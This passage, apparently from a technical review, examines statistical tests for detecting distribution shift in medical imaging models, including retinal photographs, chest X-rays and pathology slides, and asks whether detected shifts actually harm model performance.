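| Image quality | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Sex | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

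The ethnicity row rises quickly and then flattens, as an average over three easy groups and one hard one would. The test reached roughly the same detection rate with 30 images for co-morbidity as with 100 for image quality. Most of this gap follows from the groups' shares of the source. Patients with a co-morbidity made up 10% and adequate photographs 40%, so even if both were equally easy to recognise, the quality shift would need (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25 times as many images. A visible disease may also be easier to recognise than a slightly worse photograph.

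The sex row stays near the 5% false alarm rate, and more test images don't help because the network has learned nothing useful.

The output test and the kernel test each did well on some shifts. The output test detected the co-morbidity shift every time with only 100 images from each side, probably because a second eye disease changes the grader's predictions. For the uninterpretable photographs, about 50 test images were enough for the output test and the classifier test, while the kernel test needed about 200. The kernel test detected the shifts to White, Asian and African-descent patients as reliably as the classifier test did, but neither the kernel test nor the output test could detect the shift to Latin American patients or the shift to women. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each side, the kernel test detected only 42% of image-quality shifts.

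All these numbers are best read as closer to counts of patients than of photographs. Koch and colleagues drew their test images at random from a pool of thousands of patients, so few images in a source sample shared a patient. At about four photographs per patient, 500 consecutive photographs from a clinic would come from about 125 people.

### What more training images buy

In their 2023 preprint, Koch and colleagues ran much of this experiment with all their training data: 78,126 source images and every matching target image, including 46,684 of women. The classifier test then detected the shift to women 78% of the time with 100 test images each from the source and target, and 100% of the time with 500 each. By the same rough calculation as before, the network now recognised about 72% of each sex instead of 60%. Retinal photographs do contain usable information about sex, but a network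 needs a very large number of them to learn it.

Training size mattered much less for image quality. With 100 test images from each distribution, the classifier test detected the shift 100% of the time after training on all the data, 98% on half, 95% on a tenth and 72% on a hundredth (about 780 source images). The later study's 81% with 1,000 training images fits these results well. More training data hardly helped the kernel test, whose detection rate stayed between 14% and 24%. Either it needed a different training method, or the kernel could not represent the difference in quality.

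The preprint also covers handwritten digits and lymph-node images, again with large training sets. For the digits, the target set contained only partly covered ones. The classifier and kernel tests detected this shift reliably from about 100 test images, but the output test's detection rate was still low at 500. For the lymph-node images, each target set contained tissue from only one of the five hospitals. The classifier test detected these shifts very reliably and the kernel test did well from about 50 images, but the output test's performance varied greatly between hospitals. These shifts were easier to detect than most of those in the retinal images because staining differs visibly between laboratories.

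### Resolution, network and strength of the shift

The kernel test used photographs shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels, so Koch and colleagues checked whether this explained its poor results. They ran the classifier test on the same small images, with 1,000 training images from each distribution. Its detection rate for shifts in image quality fell from 81% to 45% with 100 test images, but only from 100% to 98% with 500. The kernel test detected 42% of these shifts with 500 images, so low resolution was not the main reason for its poor results.

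The paper says that sex was the exception, with power highly sensitive to image size. Its table does not support this, since the detection rate with 500 test images was 4% at full resolution and 7% at low resolution, both close to chance. The 2023 preprint does support it, with detection rates of 100% at full resolution and 66% at 96 pixels after training on all the data. Shrinking the images can reduce the detection rate only if the network has enough data to learn the signal in the first place.

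The choice of network matters most when training images are scarce. Koch and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 and with a shallow network of four convolutional layers. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each distribution, ResNet-50 detected the shift in image quality 100% of the time, ResNet-18 99% and the shallow network 18%. According to the preprint, the shallow network also reached 100% after training on all the data, which was tens of thousands of images.

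A better statistic might also compensate for a weak network. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) compares a variant of the classifier test with the standard one on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by blur, swirling or added noise. The variant had higher power for all three alterations at every severity, and it still had higher power when the researchers deliberately weakened the classifier. However, they altered the images themselves, not the mix of subgroups, and no statistic could have helped the network that learned nothing about sex from 1,000 photographs.

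Every shift so far replaced the source mix with a single subgroup. To simulate milder shifts, Koch and colleagues drew low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as often for the target as for the source. Detection rates fell as the shift weakened, but least for the classifier test. In the preprint, with the full training data, that test was still reliable at a factor of 5. But if "low-quality" means the "adequate" images, a factor of 5 raises their share from 40% to 77%, which is a drastic change for a clinic.

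In a more ordinary shift, such as a rise from 40% to 55%, ρ − π is 0.15, a quarter of the 0.60 for the complete switch. By the formula, the test then needs about 16 times as many held-out images to detect the shift about 80% of the time, or 1,600 from each side instead of 100. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the network still detects differences in image quality as well as before, even though it has to learn from two much more similar training sets.

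### Why an earlier study ranked the tests the other way

Before the medical studies, the evidence favoured the output test. Rabanser and colleagues compared detection methods on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered the images with noise, rotation, shifting, zooming and small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and they also removed images of one class. Averaged over all these shifts, the detection rates were:

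| Target images | Output test | Classifier test | Kernel test on an untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% | not run |

They concluded that the output test worked best overall and that the classifier test did badly with 100 images or fewer, but Koch and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

The studies' results differ partly because they count images differently. Rabanser and colleagues included the classifier's training images in the stated sample size, so with 100 target images it trained on 50 and tested on 50. Koch and colleagues counted training and test images separately. For most shifts, their classifier test with 500 test images also used at least 500 more for training, which the output test did not need. The total matters for a clinic, and the two studies do not really conflict when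 that total is small.

The kinds of shift also differed. Noise and rotation change a digit classifier's predictions, whereas a change in the proportion of women hardly affects a retinopathy grader's. Koch and colleagues partly blame the Bonferroni correction for the output test's weakness, but the correction can't explain the reversal, because Rabanser and colleagues applied a stricter one, for ten classes instead of five, and the output test still performed better.

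The two studies also used different statistics. Rabanser and colleagues counted the classifier's correct answers, while Koch and colleagues used logits, which usually give a more powerful test.

The accuracy bound helps explain the class-removal results in Rabanser and colleagues' data. Zeros make up about 10% of the digits, so if all of them are removed, even a perfect network could be only 55% accurate at telling the altered set from the original. If a tenth of the zeros are removed, the maximum falls to about 50.5%. The output test detected such removals 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. When the target contained only zeros, some of them also rotated or shifted, the maximum was at least 95% and the test succeeded every time with 20 images. Because the same test performed so differently in the two cases, a ranking of tests means little unless it also reports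 how strong the shifts were.

Koch and colleagues' finding that classifier tests did better than deep kernels also disagrees with Liu and colleagues, who had found the reverse on simpler images. Koch and colleagues had left classifier tests out of their 2022 paper because of that earlier result. They now suspect that the classifier did better because researchers have long experience with training classifiers and little with training kernels. If so, a better method for training kernels could put deep kernels ahead again.

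### Using an encoder that is already trained

Roschewitz and colleagues object that a classifier test requires training a new network for every batch of images. They prefer a standard kernel test on the features of a fixed encoder, which can detect a shift only if those features include the attribute that changes.

They compared encoders trained in different ways. One was the task model itself, and another had learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Others had learned from unlabelled images through SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Some of these encoders trained on ImageNet and others on medical images of the relevant type.

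Roschewitz and colleagues varied the proportion of women in target sets of chest X-rays and compared each set with 2,000 reference images. No network had trained on deployment images. The self-supervised encoders detected the shifts 85% of the time on average with 250 target images, and always with 1,000. The output test detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. Encoders trained with labels did worse than the self-supervised ones. In one of the two chest datasets, neither the task model's encoder nor the ImageNet classifier could detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with the largest target sets.

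Their explanation is that training for a task discards whatever the task doesn't require. A pneumonia detector can ignore the patient's sex and the scanner used, but a self-supervised encoder has to keep enough detail to distinguish one image from another. The encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes beat the one trained on X-rays or mammograms. The experiments do not explain this result, but it is convenient for manufacturers because encoders trained on photographs are freely available.

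The advantage reverses for prevalence shift. The published version of the study, Roschewitz and colleagues (2025), covers three shifts in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, and their reply to its reviewers gives detection rates for 1,000 target images:

| Change in the target set | Output test | Kernel test on self-supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
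| Women from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| One scanner's share from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

A model trained to recognise pneumonia detects it better than a general encoder does. For each test, s + t − 1 in the formula is high for some attributes and close to zero for others. With 250 mammogram exams of four images each, the output test detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while every trained encoder detected at least 80%.

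Nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will come, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined the output test and the kernel test. They run the two separately and apply a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. A task with two classes has three p-values, so the threshold for each is 1.7% instead of 5%. This "Duo" detector averaged close to 100% across the three chest X-ray shifts, compared with 88% for the kernel test and 60% for the output test. One reviewer correctly objected that a single test sometimes beat it, and Roschewitz and colleagues answered that they claimed only the best average. The average is the more useful measure for a monitor that has to work on an unknown shift.

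The reviewer also asked whether the encoder's features might be missing some attributes. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that self-supervised encoders detected covariate shift better than supervised ones in every scenario they tried. This is good evidence for the attributes they tested, but it can't rule out that the features miss others.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, show how much detection depends on the encoder. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their encoder was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and learns to redraw it from the compressed version. They combined its 512 features with the task model's outputs and ran one kernel test on them together. To simulate a shift, they replaced part of the target set with X-rays of men. With 500 images in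 each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half. With 4,000 images in each set, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%.

If about half the original patients were men, replacing 40% of the target with men raises their share to about 70%. This 20-point increase is not much smaller than the 26-point change in PadChest that a self-supervised encoder always detected with 1,000 images. The studies differ in other ways besides the encoder, including the hospitals, but such a large gap in detection suggests that the autoencoder's features held little information about sex.

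Shifts in other attributes of the same data were easier to detect. At 4,000 images, replacing 5% of the target with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, whereas 30% was needed for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues first guessed that rare groups are easier to detect, as the factor 1 − π implies, since young patients were 6% of the total and those over 65 were 62%. But inpatients, at 57%, were easier to detect than outpatients, at 19%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. Readability may explain this, because replacing a given part of the target changes a rare group's share more but produces an alarm only if the group's images also look different to the encoder.

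### Why sex is easier to detect in the chest than in the retina

The shift in PadChest was weaker than the one in the retinal study. The share of women fell from 51% to 25%, so the best possible accuracy was 63%, compared with 70% for the retinal photographs. The strength of the shift therefore can't explain why a few hundred chest X-rays were enough when the retinal study needed tens of thousands of photographs.

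The images themselves are one reason. A chest X-ray shows the outline of breast tissue and the size and shape of the ribcage, which usually differ between men and women. In retinal photographs, any difference between the sexes must be faint, since human experts cannot see it, and a network needs many examples to separate it from other variation between eyes.

The methods also differ. The chest study used features an encoder had already learned from a large collection, while Koch and colleagues' network had to learn the relevant features from the images being compared. A self-supervised encoder might detect the retinal sex shift with far fewer images, or might miss it altogether, but neither study tested this. Roschewitz and colleagues did include retinal photographs, and one of their encoders was RETFound, a large self-supervised model for retinal images. However, they varied the mix of three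 public datasets, which differ in country and camera, and did not vary the proportion of women. With 250 images, the combined method detected and correctly identified those dataset shifts every time, and all the self-supervised encoders did about equally well.

### When every image changes

If the target contains only images of a kind absent from the source, π is zero and the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. Tests can then work with very small samples. The kernel test that detected 97% of the software alterations made by Badea and colleagues needed only 200 chest X-rays each from the source and the target. In another experiment, with two smaller networks, a kernel test detected 57 of 60 altered sets.

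*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, a November 2026 paper by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reports the same outside medicine. They trained scene classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then switched to two others. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the harder of the two. The researchers fed the classifiers' features to ready-made tests from two open-source libraries, in batches of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the choice of test mattered as much. A Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest one, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, rarely detected it at that size. The ranking of the tests also changed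 with the network and the new collection.

Methods that score single images did worse on this shift. Their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, and at a threshold that caught 95% of one kind of image, they wrongly flagged at least 83% of the other. However, the main results give no false alarm rate for unshifted batches, so a test that raises too many false alarms would look as good as a sensitive one.

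### What a clinic could detect in a week or a month

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* assumes 100 images a day. At that rate, a new camera or processing step that changes every image is detectable within two days. A complete switch to patients with co-morbidities takes a day to detect with the output test, or about a week with a classifier test that first collects 500 training images. In chest X-rays, a large change in the proportion of women takes three days to detect with a self-supervised encoder and 40 days with features like those of Kore and colleagues. They point out that a large provider collects 4,000 new X-rays in days but a small one needs months, which may be too slow for staff to intervene.

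Milder or fainter changes take longer to detect. Detecting the rise in adequate photographs from 40% to 55% would require at least 1,600 images for testing and 1,000 for training, which would take nearly four weeks to collect. Detecting a switch to only women's retinal photographs would take ten months with a classifier trained from scratch, because the 30,000 training images must be taken after the change. The only sensible way to detect this switch is to record patients' sex.

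A manufacturer could collect images faster by pooling them from several clinics, but this speeds up detection only if the clinics change together, for example after a software update. If only one clinic in ten changes, pooling dilutes the change tenfold, and the test needs about 100 times as many images. Although the pooled images arrive ten times as fast, detection still takes about ten times as long as it would at that clinic alone.

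## Whether an alarm means the model is doing worse

A clinic that uses a retinopathy grader to find patients who need a specialist needs to know whether the grader still finds them. An image test doesn't measure this, because its p-value takes no account of the model's errors. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes this objection to tests on input data, which can be too sensitive and flag changes that don't harm performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. They would raise an alarm only when the model's errors have risen significantly.

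A model can also fail without image tests detecting a change. In a pure concept shift, the images stay the same but the correct labels change. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's photographs show a few tiny spots, and a new guideline starts to count such spots as disease. If the model still labels those photographs healthy and is right about all the others, its accuracy is 80%, but the images give a test no change to detect.

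| | Share with tiny spots | Model's answer for them | Correct answer for them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 20% | healthy | healthy | 100% |
| New guideline | 20% | healthy | diseased | 80% |

The photographs and the predictions are the same in both rows, so any monitor that uses only these will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. Its detection rate for this shift therefore equals its false alarm rate. Something similar happened when experts graded the same photographs of premature babies' eyes more severely in 2016 than in 2007. Only fresh diagnoses can reveal such a change, which limits image tests and every other method that tries to detect harm without labels.

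### Why a large change can be harmless

For a subgroup shift, simple formulas show how harm and detectability come apart. If a subgroup's share rises from π to ρ, and the model's accuracy is a₁ on that subgroup and a₀ on everything else, overall accuracy changes by

(ρ − π)(a₁ − a₀).

A classifier test beats a coin toss by (ρ − π)(s + t − 1)/2, where s + t − 1 measures how well the network recognises the subgroup. Both formulas contain the change in the subgroup's share, but the first multiplies it by the gap in performance and the second by how recognisable the subgroup is. Either factor can be large when the other is small. In the earlier camera example, poor photographs rose from 10% to 80% and the model was 20 points less accurate on them, so its accuracy fell by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. If it had been equally accurate on both kinds of photograph, its accuracy would not have fallen, but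 the new cameras would have been just as easy to detect.

Whether a shift is harmful can also depend on the performance measure. The EyePACS results suggest that at a clinic that saw only White patients, the model would be slightly more accurate than average but miss a larger share of the disease. At a clinic that saw only Indian patients, it would be slightly less accurate but miss a smaller share.

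Podkopaev and Ramdas use artificial data to illustrate a harmless prevalence shift. Each case has, in effect, one informative number, centred on −2 for one class and 2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. If 70% of cases belong to the second class, the best rule is wrong 2.1% of the time. If that share falls to 30%, the same rule is wrong 3.0% of the time, so a large change in prevalence does little damage. They then move the centres to −1 and 1, so that the classes overlap more. With 25% of cases in the second class, the best rule is now wrong 12.7% of the time. The same rule's error rate rises to 26.0% if the share grows to 75%, and falls to 8.7% if the share shrinks to 10%.

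The size of a shift does limit the harm, as long as the relation between image and label stays the same. If a shift moves a share d of the total probability from some images to others, accuracy can change by at most d. The best possible classifier would tell source from target with an accuracy of ½ + d/2. So if no network could do this more than 51% of the time, d would be at most 2%, and the task model could lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. But a clinic never knows how well the best possible network would do. A trained network that reaches only 51% may have missed the difference, as the networks in the retinal study missed the difference in sex.

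### Two separate hypotheses

Dolin and colleagues propose testing the data and the model's performance separately. For the data, the null hypothesis is P = Q. For performance, let M_P and M_Q be the model's score on the source and target data, for example its accuracy, and let τ be the largest fall the clinic will accept. The hypotheses are then

H₀: M_P − M_Q ≤ τ and H₁: M_P − M_Q > τ.

A variant tests whether the score M_Q has fallen below a fixed minimum, regardless of its earlier value. In the proposed scheme, a clinic first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests the model's performance, and if performance has fallen too far, it looks for the patients affected. The first stage includes a test for concept shift, which needs diagnoses because it compares images and labels together.

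The performance test needs diagnoses too, but sometimes only a few. Suppose a grader was 93% accurate at validation and the clinic accepts a fall of five points, so the test is whether accuracy has dropped below 88%. If true accuracy is now 79%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs diagnoses for about 95 randomly chosen photographs to detect the drop 80% of the time. If it is 86%, the test needs about 1,700. Both figures treat the 93% as exact. Checking sensitivity takes more labelling, because sensitivity is measured only on diseased eyes. If one patient in ten has the disease, the clinic has to label about ten photographs to get one it can use.

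A model can also get worse on one kind of image and better on another while its average performance stays the same. To detect this, Dolin and colleagues suggest a two-sample test on the images, each paired with whether the model's prediction was right. However, this test can raise an alarm when only the mix of images has changed, so an alarm alone does not establish harm.

### Tracking errors when some diagnoses arrive

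Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works as follows:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is called the risk.
2. On labelled source images, compute an upper confidence bound U for the source risk.
3. As diagnoses arrive from the clinic, keep updating a lower confidence bound L for the risk in use.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

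In their simulation with overlapping classes, U was about 2.5 points above the estimated risk with 1,000 source cases. With a source risk of 12.7% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm is raised when L passes about 20%. Because L is a cautious estimate, the true risk has to be higher still. The method is therefore slow to detect harm that only just exceeds the tolerance.

This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also covers concept shift. It needs correct labels for a fair sample of the clinic's images, though the labels can arrive late. If a clinic learns the diagnosis only for patients whom the model refers, the calculation leaves out the cases the model missed. Risk tracking is still a standard baseline, for example in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

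Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried it on altered images. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it digits with motion blur, zigzag lines or a change of position, and tested whether the error rate had risen by 10%. Only the change of position was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to everyday photographs. For each photograph, the model gave a set of labels that was supposed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

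### Disagreement between models that fit the source data

Without labels, a monitor can't measure the model's errors directly and needs a substitute. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement between models. Many different models can reach about the same accuracy on the source data. These models must mostly agree on images like those in the source data, but they can disagree on unfamiliar images. When they do, the source data give no reason to trust one over another.

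Their test, the Detectron, looks for such differences on purpose:

1. Take the task model f and a small set of unlabelled target images, perhaps 20.
2. Train a new model g of the same type. Reward it for correct answers on the labelled source images and for answers that differ from f's on the target images.
3. Keep the second reward small. With m target images, each one has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than one correct answer on a source image. Stop early if accuracy on held-out source images drops by more than 5%.
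4. Set aside the target images on which g disagrees with f, and train another model on the rest. Do this up to five times.
5. Record the disagreement rate, which is the share of target images on which at least one new model disagreed with f.
6. Repeat the procedure 100 times with sets of m unused source images in place of the target images. Raise an alarm if the target's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of these results.

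Classifier tests set aside images for the final comparison because a network can memorise the images it trains on. The Detectron trains and measures on the same target images, which is useful when there are only 20 of them. The networks can memorise these images too, but they can equally memorise the source sets in step 6, so the comparison is still fair. The method requires a lot of training, but the manufacturer can do most of it before deployment.

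On Camelyon17, the collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals, the Detectron detected a change of hospital 97% of the time with only 10 target images. A deep kernel test detected it 42% of the time, the output test 16% and a classifier test 11%. The shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 was harder to detect. With 50 images, a version of the Detectron that measures the combined models' uncertainty detected it 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the best other method.

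These results show that the Detectron is sensitive, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Accuracy dropped in all three of the paper's main benchmarks, so none of them included a harmless shift. The threshold in step 6 comes from unchanged data, so the 5% false alarm rate applies when nothing has changed and doesn't measure how often a harmless shift sets off an alarm.

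The Detectron assumes covariate shift. No test can identify concept shift without labels, but the output test can identify a prevalence shift if the images within each diagnosis stay the same. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limit when they write that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. The Detectron also relies on the link between disagreement and error. If every model of the chosen type that fits the source data makes the same mistake on the new images, the models will not disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss harmful shifts when the task model comes from an unsuitable class of models.

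D3M, a later method introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), is designed to avoid alarms for harmless shifts and doesn't need the source data once the model is in use. According to the paper, the method's guarantees for both kinds of shift depend on certain assumptions, and its detection rate varies more from one run to the next.

### Predicting the model's errors

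Another substitute is a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If a grader fails mainly on blurred photographs, the second model only has to recognise blur. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) turns such predictions into an alarm.

They first train the error estimator on labelled source data. They then use further labelled data to choose two cutoffs, one above which the true error counts as high and one above which the estimator flags a case. They choose the pair that catches the most high-error cases while keeping the share of flagged cases with low true error to at most 20%. In use, they track the share of images flagged.

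An inequality links the flagged share to the true share of high-error images. Write P(·) and Q(·) for probabilities in the source and target data. Then

Q(high error) ≥ Q(flagged and high error)
= Q(flagged) − Q(flagged and low error)
≥ Q(flagged) − P(flagged and low error).

The last step is to assume that wrongly flagged images are no more common at the clinic than in the source data. (In continuous use, this applies to the average up to each point in time.) Suppose the estimator flags 10% of source photographs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly, and flags 25% at the clinic. If the assumption holds, at least 23% of the clinic's photographs have high error, and the alarm is justified. But if a new camera gives photographs a tint that affects the estimator but not the grader, the estimator might wrongly flag 17% of all the clinic's photographs. Flagged photographs with high error would then still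 make up 8% of the total, as in the source data.

Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly. As evidence that violations are small, they report that the proportion of flags that were wrong stayed nearly the same after simulated shifts, almost always below 25%. However, a steady proportion doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. If 20% of flags are still wrong when the flagged share rises from 10% to 25%, wrongly flagged photographs have risen from 2% to 5% of all photographs. The bound is then 23%, which is higher than the true figure of 20%. That error would not matter here, but it could with a smaller shift.

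The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If the model starts making errors of a kind the estimator never learned to predict, the flagged share may not change.

Amoukou and colleagues tested their monitor on celebrity photographs by making blond men, on whom the task model did badly, much more common partway through. Their error estimator accounted for only 35% of the variation in errors on source data, but the monitor's bound closely followed the one calculated from the true errors. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error was much slower to raise an alarm. On American census data, with natural differences between states and years, their monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler one detected 1%. Only about 2% of their monitor's alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.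 Even so, a clinic could not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that its model was fine.

### Detected shifts that did no damage

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear example of a harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used angles from 0° to 175° as the source and from 180° to 355° as the target. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier recognised the objects as well as before. When they shuffled all the angles together, the tests found no shift. The slight lean of the sixes in MNIST, described earlier, was also detectable and harmless.

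To separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling only the images that a classifier test most confidently assigns to the target data. If the task model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than labelling every image, but it can exaggerate the damage. Suppose poor photographs rise from 40% to 55% of the total, and the grader is right on 75% of these and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy falls from 87% to 84%. The most target-like photographs would all be poor, so the check would give an accuracy of 75%.

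In a more realistic case, Kore and colleagues followed a chest X-ray classifier at a Canadian hospital group through the arrival of COVID-19, comparing samples of 500 images from different months. A kernel test on image features and model outputs detected the change after some delay, but the classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. When they simulated a change in the share of patients from each of two hospital sites, the averaged performance scores changed by less than 3%, though the scores for individual diseases varied more.

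This is good evidence that a detectable shift can leave average performance unchanged, but weaker evidence that the pandemic did the model no harm. AUC depends only on how the model ranks diseased images against healthy ones, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold produces many more false alarms or missed cases. An average over 14 findings can also hide a serious problem with one of them. In Boston, Merkow and colleagues found that a model became markedly worse at detecting an enlarged heart during the same months. The Canadian labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected those reports too.

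In pathology, two hospitals with similarly large shifts had opposite results. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that classifies a tissue image by comparing it with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue. They used three of the Camelyon17 hospitals, which share a type of scanner, as the reference. The other two have different scanners:

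| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance from the reference, compared with ordinary variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with ordinary variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | down about 0.25 | up 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | down 0.05 to 0.06 | up 0.09 to 0.12 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary, was twice as large for the harmless shift as for the harmful one. Guan and Zhou call input shift "unsigned" because its size does not indicate whether performance will fall or rise.

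They also suggest monitoring the model's confidence. Their index is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it runs from 0 (complete indecision) to 1 (complete certainty). The index moved in the same direction as performance in all 20 batches from each hospital. But each batch contained 5,000 images, and hospital 4 supplied only 34,904 in total, so its batches overlapped heavily. The comparison effectively rests on two hospitals. A model that becomes confidently wrong would also score high, so the index needs testing on many more shifts.

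### Changing the features without changing the output

In all these examples, the same uncontrolled difference between datasets changed both the images and the model's performance. Badea and colleagues instead constructed a change whose effect on the model they knew exactly.

They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, trained on different American collections and tested on images from a third. Inside each classifier, the last layer turns 1,024 features into scores for the possible findings. If h is the list of features, the scores are

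z = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Any change δ for which Wδ = 0 alters the features and leaves the scores alone, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. For example, if a score were simply the sum of two features, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second would not affect it. With 1,024 features and only a few scores, there are many such directions. Each classifier had 18 outputs, seven of which were effectively dead, and this left 1,013 independent directions that changed no output.

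Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the features vary most, removed the part of it that affects the outputs, and shifted every image's features along what was left. They used three step sizes in each of the two classifiers, which gave six altered sets. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

A kernel test on the features raised an alarm for all six sets, while the same kind of test on the five monitored outputs raised none. The features had changed, so every alarm was correct, but the predictions were the same as before. For each classifier, the kernel statistics ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those from 30 realistic image alterations, so the steps were not unreasonably large.

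The feature test also missed some changes. It first compressed the features to their 64 main components, and it raised no alarms when the researchers made a change in a direction outside those components. In two smaller networks, they also made the opposite kind of change, adding the same amount to all the scores. The output test detected the four largest of these six changes, and the feature test detected none. A feature test is therefore not just a more sensitive version of an output test.

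The construction shows only that this can happen, because no real scanner would move features along such a carefully chosen direction. The 30 software alterations described earlier give a better idea of how often it happens. For a typical alteration, about 13% of the squared change in features lay in directions that affect the five monitored outputs, compared with 0.5% for a random change. The alterations therefore affected the outputs much more than random changes would, but the other 87% of the squared change, which a feature test could still detect, had no effect on them. This is consistent with the higher alarm rate for features (97%) than for outputs (52%).

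### Which signals predicted the harm

A signal could still be useful if it grew with the harm to the model's performance. Badea and colleagues tested this by comparing each altered set with the same 2,000 images before alteration. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). For each signal, they used nine of the ten types of alteration in one classifier to learn how the signal related to harm, then predicted the harm from the tenth type in the other classifier.

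The baseline prediction was always the average harm from the nine known types of alteration, and it was off by 0.0148 on average. Predictions from the change in the mean predicted probabilities were off by 0.0068. Two other signals based on outputs also beat the baseline after a correction for multiple comparisons. The two feature signals did not, with average errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, even though the feature test had detected nearly every alteration.

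The ranking changed with the measure of harm. In this table, each figure is the signal's error divided by the baseline's error, so a figure below 1 means the signal was useful:

| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Kernel statistic on predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
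| Kernel statistic on features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Share flagged by an error estimator | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, and the F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The best signal for the Brier score was the worst of these four for AUC and F1. One reason is that the Brier score is calculated from the predicted probabilities, so a signal based on their average is already related to it. AUC depends on the ranking of the images, which can stay the same when all the probabilities rise together. Only the Brier comparison had a significance test planned in advance, so the other columns are suggestive at most.

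Badea and colleagues had planned to use classifiers with an average AUC of at least 0.75, but theirs scored 0.733 and 0.714. The plan did not cover what to do if both failed, so they kept the classifiers and narrowed their claims. The low scores do not affect the algebra, but a better classifier might lose accuracy in a different way and change the ranking of signals. The two smaller networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772, gave the same main result: the feature test detected all six changes that left the outputs unchanged, and the output test detected none of them. The mean predicted probabilities again predicted the Brier score best, but the feature signals also beat the baseline, so their failure in the first experiment may not be general.

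None of the 30 alterations changed the mix of patients, so the study provides little evidence about subgroup shift. It was also a poor test of Amoukou and colleagues' method, because the error estimators accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. The researchers say the result should not count against the method.

### What an image alarm is good for

Defenders of image tests can accept this, because they don't claim that an alarm proves harm. Koch and colleagues consider a change in the mix reason enough to investigate, since the validated accuracy no longer applies even if the model does just as well. The tissue model at hospital 5 did slightly better than before, but Guan and Zhou needed labels to establish this.

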